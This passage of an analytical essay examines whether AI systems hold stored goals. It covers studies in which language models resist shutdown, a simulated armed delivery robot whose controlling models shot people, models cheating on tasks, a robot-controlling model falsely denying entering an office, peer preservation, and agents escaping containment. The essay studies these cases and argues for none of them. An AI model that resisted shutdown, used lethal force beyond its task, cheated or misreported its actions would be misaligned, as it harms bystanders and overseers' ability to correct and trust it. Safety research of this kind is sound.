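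It is also unclear how far DeepMind's remedy extends. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran Palisade's maths test more than 100,000 times on thirteen models. Eight resisted shutdown at least once in 1,000 trials when given no instruction about it, and six did when instructed to allow it. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed shutdown unless the researchers told them not to.

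Grok 4 was the most persistent, resisting shutdown in about 93% of trials with no instruction and in 72% when the user's message told it to allow shutdown. The rate was still 67% when the message made clear that this applied even to unfinished tasks, but fell to 2% when the message said that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Yet when the researchers moved the ordinary instruction to the system prompt, which is supposed to carry more authority, Grok 4 resisted in 97% of trials. This is hard to explain by unclear wording alone, since the wording was no less clear. DeepMind did not try its own prompt on Grok 4.

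In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) gives several reasons to interpret these figures cautiously. The tests used only one task, solving maths problems, and the models would have harmed nobody by continuing. When the user's message asked for compliance, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, while the rate fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3. He infers that the results for the other twelve models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. This inference is too strong for the condition without instructions, in which GPT-5 and o3 also resisted about nine times in ten. But he is right that the tests do not show what a model would do if it understood that continuing would cause a catastrophe.

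### A package, a gun and five models

In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave five models the same instructions, whereas the shutdown tests mostly vary the instructions. In November 2026 they put each model in charge of a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. The model's only task was to deliver a package. At each step it received a picture from the robot's camera and chose what to do.

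In one scene, an aggressive protester blocked the warehouse entrance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then carried on with the delivery. In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. A model with no shootings in 30 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 10%, but the difference between the models is far too large to be chance.

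All five models had the same package to deliver, so the written task can't explain the gap. The most likely cause is training, but companies don't publish enough about it to show which part of it is responsible. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra come from the same company, which suggests that a developer can change this behaviour from one model to the next.

The two kinds of shooting also need different explanations. Removing the protester clears the way for the delivery, so GPT-5.6 may have pursued its task with too little restraint. Shooting the attacker does not help deliver the package, so Gemini 4 Neon presumably acted on something like a trained concern for people in danger, with terrible judgement about how to help. More concern for others might therefore not have prevented both. One could test the first explanation by having the protester stand beside the entrance instead of in front of it.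 If GPT-5.6 still fired, the delivery would not be the reason.

GPT-5.6 does not always put its task first. In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told models that they were research agents who had made several discoveries and had to report on their progress. One discovery was dangerous, such as a fast way to break common encryption, and the prompt mentioned that reports often leaked to the military. GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports and also deleted the result in 57% of runs. An agent that cared only about its written task would have reported everything. However, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the evaluation group METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same environment. It is hard to find one goal that would predict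 both the withheld findings and the cheating.

Restraint also depends on whether a model recognises what is in front of it. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five recent Claude models six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then through a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers chose the scenes to provoke failures, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Misperception does not explain every failure. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had.

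Models may show even less restraint when the harm is the task itself. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a test in which the organisation Robocurve asked three AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to do five hazardous things with real robot arms. Robocurve recorded 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. A trial without a refusal did not necessarily end in harm, since an arm can also fail through clumsiness. The delivery robot's prompt, by contrast, never asked for violence, so the models that refrained from it did not have to disobey anyone.

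### Consistent and inconsistent errors

GPT-5.6 left the protester alone in 9 of 30 runs, although the task and the scene were the same each time. Such variation matters for the dispute about goals, because an agent that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is consistent in this way. They ran each model on the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

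error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely its results scatter around their own average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance its *incoherence*:

incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a user asks an agent to order 10 boxes. If it orders 14 every time, the bias squared is 16, the variance is 0 and the incoherence is 0. If it orders 6 half the time and 14 the other half, the bias squared is 0, the variance is 16 and the incoherence is 1. If it alternates between 10 and 14, the bias squared and the variance are both 4 and the incoherence is 0.5.

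Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Variance still accounted for a much larger share of the error in the longer half of the runs than in the shorter half, though both halves were about equally accurate.

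Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to that point, but bias fell faster with size than variance did. The networks seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

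One objection is that a more incoherent model isn't necessarily more erratic, because incoherence is only the proportion of error due to variance. If a larger model cuts bias squared from 8 to 1 and variance from 8 to 4, its incoherence rises from 50% to 80% even though both kinds of error shrink.

The measure is also hard to interpret for rare but serious actions. If a shooting is scored as 1 and restraint as 0, GPT-5.6's 21 shootings in 30 runs give an error of 0.7, of which 0.49 is bias and 0.21 is variance, so the incoherence is 30%. For a model that resists shutdown in 2 trials out of 100, the same calculation gives 98%. For outcomes scored this way, incoherence is one minus the failure rate, so it is the same whether the two cases were random slips or the only two in which the model judged that resistance would work.

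An agent can also have a stable goal even if its results vary. A weak chess player may lose in a different way every week but still want to win every time. Testing whether an agent has a stable goal would require changing the goal and seeing whether its varied attempts shift with it, which this study did not do.

The most important limitation, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that their tasks had clear right answers and they saw no meaningful gap between what the models' training rewarded and what its designers intended. They worry that where such a gap exists, it would come to dominate the error as models improve, because better models would reliably do the wrong thing. Godzik's simulated robots had this kind of gap, since they earned top scores for speed without going anywhere. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers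 but didn't change the bias. An agent in the world often can't use this method, since it can't unsend an email or take back a shot, but it may be able to reduce variance by checking its work before acting.

All the models in the study date from 2025. Some failures of newer models are fairly consistent by the same measure, with an incoherence of 30% for GPT-5.6 in the protester scene and 38% for Fable 5.1's false denials. Researchers built these scenes to bring out particular failures, so the figures do not show how newer models usually go wrong, but they do show that a recent model can repeat the same serious error in most of its runs.

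## What the cases imply for advanced AI

Forecasters of advanced AI usually assume one kind of agent, but the nine cases include several. For each case, the table lists answers to the four questions from the opening section.

| Case | What shaped it | What it represents | What body and surroundings contribute | What happens when conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Hutter's definition | Possible environments and total future reward | No body; the environment supplies only observations and rewards | It revises its predictions and goes on maximising reward |
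| *E. coli* | Natural selection | Recent concentrations, not food | Swimming turns a difference in space into a change over time | It swims to a sugar it can't use |
| Brooks's robots | Designers' wiring | Mostly current readings; a destination in Allen and Toto | Stopped wheels tell Herbert's arm to start | Herbert grips a hand as if it were a can; Toto finds another route |
| Evolved robot | 240 generations of scoring | Light, floor and battery level; no confirmed goal | A lamp marks the charger | It follows the lamp and runs out of power |
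| Infants | Inheritance and experience | A direction to reach in; later, an outcome | Posture and the toy's movement affect what they do | They search in the old place, but often succeed if they stand up |
| Rats | Natural selection and training with food | The food and its value, though habits can ignore both | Hunger and illness change what food is worth | They press less for spoiled food, unless pressing is a habit |
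| Agents with needs | Designers' simulated chemistry or formula | Nothing in Egbert's cells; a set point in Keramati and Gutkin's agent | Metabolism steers the cells | The cells leave food they can't use; the agent works for saccharin |
| Trained networks | Reward | Cheese, a corner of the maze, or routes for boxes | The game supplies cues that go with reward | The CoinRun network runs past the coin |
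| Language-model agents | Human text, reward and instructions | The written task, plus whatever training left | Each result becomes text for the next step | Some resist shutdown during a task but not after it |

### What needed a stored goal

Much of the seemingly purposeful behaviour in these cases occurred without a represented goal. Bacteria climbed gradients, Herbert collected cans, and Floreano and Mondada's robot reached its charger in time. Each could sense a cue that usually accompanied the outcome, such as a rising concentration, a broken light beam or a bright lamp, and followed that cue even when it no longer led to the outcome.

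Other behaviour is harder to explain without a stored goal. The robot Toto headed for places that its sonars could not detect. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed a lever less after the food it delivered had been paired with illness, even though no press had delivered the food since. A stored goal helps an agent even in situations its designers did not foresee, if the agent can work out how to reach it.

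Stored goals are hard to avoid in a general-purpose machine because its owner has to tell it which of many jobs to do. The theorem by Richens and colleagues also implies that an agent competent at enough jobs must contain a model of its world. Neither point implies that the machine will maximise anything, since a goal can be limited, as when a person wants a cup of coffee but not as much coffee as possible.

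### What three accounts predict

Suppose three equally capable robots deliver medicine in a hospital. The first maximises the number of deliveries. The second has no stored goal and responds to cues such as a full tray or a ringing bell. The third must keep its body in working order, and delivers medicine because the hospital gives it power and repairs in return.

| | Maximiser of an objective | Situated agent with no stored goal | Self-maintaining body |
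|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Resists if shutdown would cost more deliveries than resisting | Has no reason to resist, but may avoid a person as it avoids a chair | Resists even when it has nothing to deliver |
| Resources | Takes whatever would allow more deliveries | Takes only what its mechanisms respond to | Takes what it needs, perhaps with some in reserve |
| Correction | Resists a change of objective that would mean fewer deliveries | Doesn't defend a goal, but has none to edit | Accepts new tasks, but not changes that endanger it |
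| Unfamiliar conditions | Looks for another way to deliver | Follows the old cues, wherever they lead | Protects itself first and may abandon the delivery |
| Long tasks | Keeps the same aim throughout | Continues while its surroundings prompt each step | Breaks off to recharge or cool down |

The evidence is strongest on how agents behave in unfamiliar conditions. The evolved robot, the CoinRun network and heavily trained rats all followed their old cues, which fits the situated account. Rats with less training adjusted to the spoiled food, which fits the maximiser account better. Since practice can change which account fits the same animal, it may be a mistake to look for a single account of a whole agent.

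Google DeepMind's shutdown tests count against the self-maintaining account of current language models, because the models stopped resisting once they had submitted their answers. The tests don't distinguish between the other two accounts, because a model that calculated what it would lose by stopping and a model with a habit of getting round obstacles would both have resisted during the task and complied afterwards. Researchers could try to tell these apart by blocking the model's usual way of avoiding shutdown. A maximiser should look for another way, while a model with only a simple habit should fail to avoid shutdown.

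The prediction about resources is almost untested. GPT-OSS-20B's habit of picking up useless keys looks more like a response to a familiar cue than a plan to gain power. A body with needs does not guarantee moderation either. Keramati and Gutkin's agents learned to act before a need arose, so an agent that expected a shortage might hoard.

Whether an AI accepts correction matters most for safety, but the cases provide the least evidence about it. The closest test was DeepMind's, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by a newer model once its instructions were clear enough. The erratic errors that Hägele and colleagues measured on long tasks fit the maximiser account poorly, but they don't refute it.

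### Would a machine want to survive?

The best-known argument about the first row of that table took place in 2019. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, published Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, which argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means, not the goal.
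2. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection built it into them.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. They therefore have no survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

Zador and LeCun argued that intelligence and dominance are separate, citing other clever animals. Orangutans, for example, live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance.

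*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the computer scientist Stuart Russell's reply under LeCun's Facebook post. Russell agreed that nobody would need to install an instinct. In his example, a robot's only reward is for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1%. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses. It would press however small the risk, provided that pressing carried no penalty.

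Zador and LeCun both questioned that condition. Zador pointed out that attacking people is dangerous because they may retaliate. If pressing the button carried a 2% chance that somebody would retaliate by stopping the robot, the robot's expected reward would be only 0.98, so it would leave the button alone. LeCun said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" not to put safeguards in the objective. A penalty of 0.02 for pressing the button has the same effect as Zador's retaliation.

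Russell complained that his critics were changing his example, and he was right, but outside that example the result depends on which numbers are chosen. His calculation proves that an objective can supply a reason to survive without any survival instinct, but not how often that reason will outweigh everything else. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* found that "confusion hangs thick in the air" on both sides.

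In the exchange, LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. Russell took this as proof that clever people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system. LeCun took it as proof that people can correct such mistakes, and argued that machines would be easier to correct than people because engineers can change their objectives directly. Facebook's software could not resist such a change, but a capable maximiser has a reason to prevent it, and LeCun's remedy assumes that the machine won't.

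LeCun also said that the robot's interest in survival would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. DeepMind's models behaved much like this after submitting their answers. His point is less reassuring for a task with no natural end, such as another participant's example of making as much money as possible on the stock market.

By 2026, LeCun was proposing machines with explicit objectives. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes a system that uses a model of the world to find actions leading to a target state, which makes it very similar to the kind of agent in Russell's example. LeCun still expects it to be safe. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he wants guardrails built into the objective and compares the problem to making aircraft safe. In a talk quoted in *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasts this approach with language models, which developers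 try to make safe by fine-tuning.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, takes up Russell's argument in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He says that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set subgoals will realise that it has to survive to do what people ask of it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies in the same article that a person sent for coffee doesn't start accumulating the world's resources. But people have many other concerns that restrain them, as Thorstad's bank robbery example showed, so her reply depends on machines having such concerns too.

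Hinton also told an audience that a chatbot copied itself to another server because it did not want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine connects the story to a test by Apollo Research, in which the researchers told the model to achieve its goal at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. Hinton said he had relied on a report about Claude 4. If the magazine has identified the right test, the test is poor evidence that models "want to survive like we do", but it fits Russell's argument, in which a machine protects itself so that it can complete a task.

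Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, moderated the 2019 exchange and thought both sides had a point. He has since moved much closer to Russell. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), he calls staying in operation a stepping stone to almost any other goal. He also identifies imitation as a source of survival behaviour that neither side discussed in 2019. Natural selection never acted on language models, but they learn from text by people it did act on, who had goals and wanted to live.

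This weakens the step from Zador and LeCun's third premise to their conclusion, even without Russell's argument. *AI Safety* (2026) gives a possible example in peer preservation, where a model breaks safety rules to protect another AI. Protecting the other AI doesn't help with the user's task and puts the model itself at risk, so imitation of human loyalty is a plausible explanation. A proper test would compare models trained with and without text about loyalty and survival.

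### A predictor without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building a system that has no goals of its own. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances* (the things a system can do in the world), and claim that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true, and it would carry no memory from one question to the next.

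*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training could produce such a system. An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "I must not be switched off" learns to write similar sentences. For Scientist AI, software would first turn the sentence into a record that a certain person wrote it on a certain date. The model would then have to explain why the person wrote it, and estimate separately whether it was true. Bengio and his colleagues specify what this software must do but have not supplied a finished version.

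Scientist AI would also train on a fixed set of data, so the consequences of its answers would not affect its training. An ordinary agent, by contrast, earns rewards for the consequences of its actions. Scientist AI could predict that an answer would start a panic, but it would receive no reward for starting or preventing one. A separate check would use the model to estimate how much each answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, and would withhold the answer if the increase was too large.

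Bengio and his colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number. The argument for a small *R* is that a major harm would require many coordinated errors about risk, and few predictors make errors that fit together. The argument for a small *C* is that training never rewards such errors for their effects.

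One worry is that a planner could develop inside the predictor, as one did in the Sokoban network. But that network earned rewards for the results of its moves, and this training gives no such rewards. A predictor might still need to work out plans to forecast what people will do. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden agent would have to reveal itself in the model's stated explanations or keep making errors that count against it. They concede that the model could hold beliefs it can't express in words.

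A more damaging objection is that people want AI to do things. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carrying out the answers. In April 2026, Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he now wants to build a safe agent in much this way. The program would estimate how likely each action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The safety case published that July does not cover such agents.

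Even a predictor that only answers questions can have large effects. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* notes that its answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to do it. The check on harmful answers is meant to catch this, but it depends on the predictor detecting the danger. Such a predictor might also come too late. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview with Wiblin, and a model as large as the leading companies' would cost billions. Meanwhile, *From AGI to ASI* expects economic pressure to keep pushing developers towards systems that need less human oversight.

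### Giving machines needs, or taking away their tools

Di Paolo imagines almost the opposite of Scientist AI. His robot would lose any skill it didn't practise, but practising could make it overheat, so it would constantly have to balance its skills against its temperature and energy. He told Quanta Magazine that such a robot "would not be indifferent to anything it does". It might ask to put a job off until tomorrow, or refuse to go to Mars because the trip was too risky.

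In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) thinks that any generally intelligent agent will need drives such as curiosity and self-preservation to cope with a dangerous and changing world. He also expects people to understand machines better if they share some of our drives, just as we understand why a bee stings when somebody swats at it.

The problem with this design is that it builds in self-preservation, the motive that Russell feared would appear as a by-product. Di Paolo's robot always has a reason to resist shutdown, whereas the coffee robot has none once it has delivered the coffee. Minai also lists dominance-seeking among the drives that grow out of self-preservation. It is also doubtful that useful machines need this drive. In Schlatter and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4 could do its maths problems while always allowing shutdown unless the researchers told it not to.

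Bengio and colleagues list more modest measures, such as narrowing an agent's knowledge, reducing its available actions and shortening its plans. These measures work even when nobody knows what the agent wants.

But a limit only blocks the routes that its designer thought of, much as Brooks's wiring only covered the conflicts he foresaw. Bengio reports that in 2026 AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. An agent without hands can also use words to get people to act for it. When researchers gave GPT-4 an account on a site for hiring people, it told a suspicious worker that it had poor eyesight and needed help with a test meant to keep out machines. The researchers had also given it a false name and a credit card, so this was hardly an escape.

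Strict limits also make an agent less useful. Minai argues that a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need autonomy, creativity and the ability to revise its plans, or it would constantly have to ask for instructions. He probably exaggerates when he says it would need all thirteen abilities on his list, which include doing things that humans can't. Still, an owner who has to approve every routine action, such as bringing a glass of water, will be tempted to remove the limits.

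### Looking for the goal inside

Developers could instead try to identify a system's goals and change them. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* calls for research on measuring, locating and controlling goals inside AI systems. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* accepts that behaviour is what worries people, but argues that examining a system's structure is probably the only practical way to predict it. A commenter adds that a system with a goal could temporarily behave in any way to deceive people. For example, a delivery robot whose goal was to keep its job would deliver parcels perfectly throughout the test.

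Inspectors may also miss a goal that is there, particularly in a language model, which is much harder to read than the small Sokoban network. Minai expects inspection to become infeasible in very large systems that keep learning on their own. Even an inspector who found the Sokoban network's targets could have failed to predict which route it would take, because its preference for short routes came from how its search worked.

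### Almost always acceptable

Minai concludes that nobody will ever solve alignment completely. He proposes "bounded alignment", by analogy with bounded rationality, the idea that people make decisions that are good enough rather than perfect. An agent meets this standard if its behaviour is "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal" to almost everyone it affects, which is all that people expect of each other or of a trained dog.

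His reasons are that people disagree about values, that no instruction rules out every harmful way of following it, and that an agent that keeps learning may change the values it started with. He adds that the abilities that make such an agent useful would also let it deceive and disobey. He therefore wants developers to teach values from the earliest stage of training, as parents do with children, instead of adding them to a finished model. He regards kill switches as futile.

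His case against *perfect* alignment is convincing, but he concludes too much from the fact that a capable agent could do harm. Most adults could poison a neighbour, but we can infer little from that about how many will. His remark about kill switches also applies better to future independent machines that learn constantly than to today's language models, which their developers can withdraw.

A bigger difficulty is that behaving acceptably "almost always" allows far more failures in software than in an animal. A dog can bite only one person at a time, but an AI system that has 100 million conversations a day and behaves acceptably in 9,999 out of 10,000 still behaves unacceptably 10,000 times a day. Many copies can also make the same mistake at once. The safety case for Scientist AI also claims only that the probability of disaster is low, but it at least includes an attempt to estimate that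 probability. Minai's standard needs a maximum failure rate, and probably a much stricter one for actions that can't be undone.

### Is a system safer without an explicit goal?

*E. coli* and Allen's lowest layer can't scheme against anyone, mostly because they can do so little. Giving Allen an explicit goal, such as the coordinates of a charger, would not have made it dangerous. A capable language model that had no stored goal and acted only from habits might never work persistently towards one harmful end, which would remove the worst part of Russell's worry. But a habit of getting round obstacles could still lead it to get round a person trying to switch it off.

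Such a model would also be harder to correct than one with an explicit goal, which an engineer can edit. If developers don't know which habit caused a problem, they have to retrain the model and hope that this removes the right one.

A general-purpose system has to get its task from somewhere, so designers often have to choose where to keep the goal. *AI Safety* describes a version of Scientist AI in which a separate program receives the goal, makes the plan and proposes the actions, while the predictor only estimates what would happen. An engineer can read the goal in that program and change it. This seems better than leaving the goal somewhere in billions of connection strengths, although a capable planner with a clearly written bad goal could do more damage than a system with inconsistent habits.

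A readable goal is useful only if it drives the behaviour. GPT-5.6's instruction was to deliver a package, and nobody reading it would have expected a shooting. Developers can test whether the written goal drives an agent's behaviour by giving the agent many different tasks in the same surroundings. If it shoots the protester whether its task is to deliver a package, water the plants or wait by the door, some other goal is driving the shooting, and developers need to find it.
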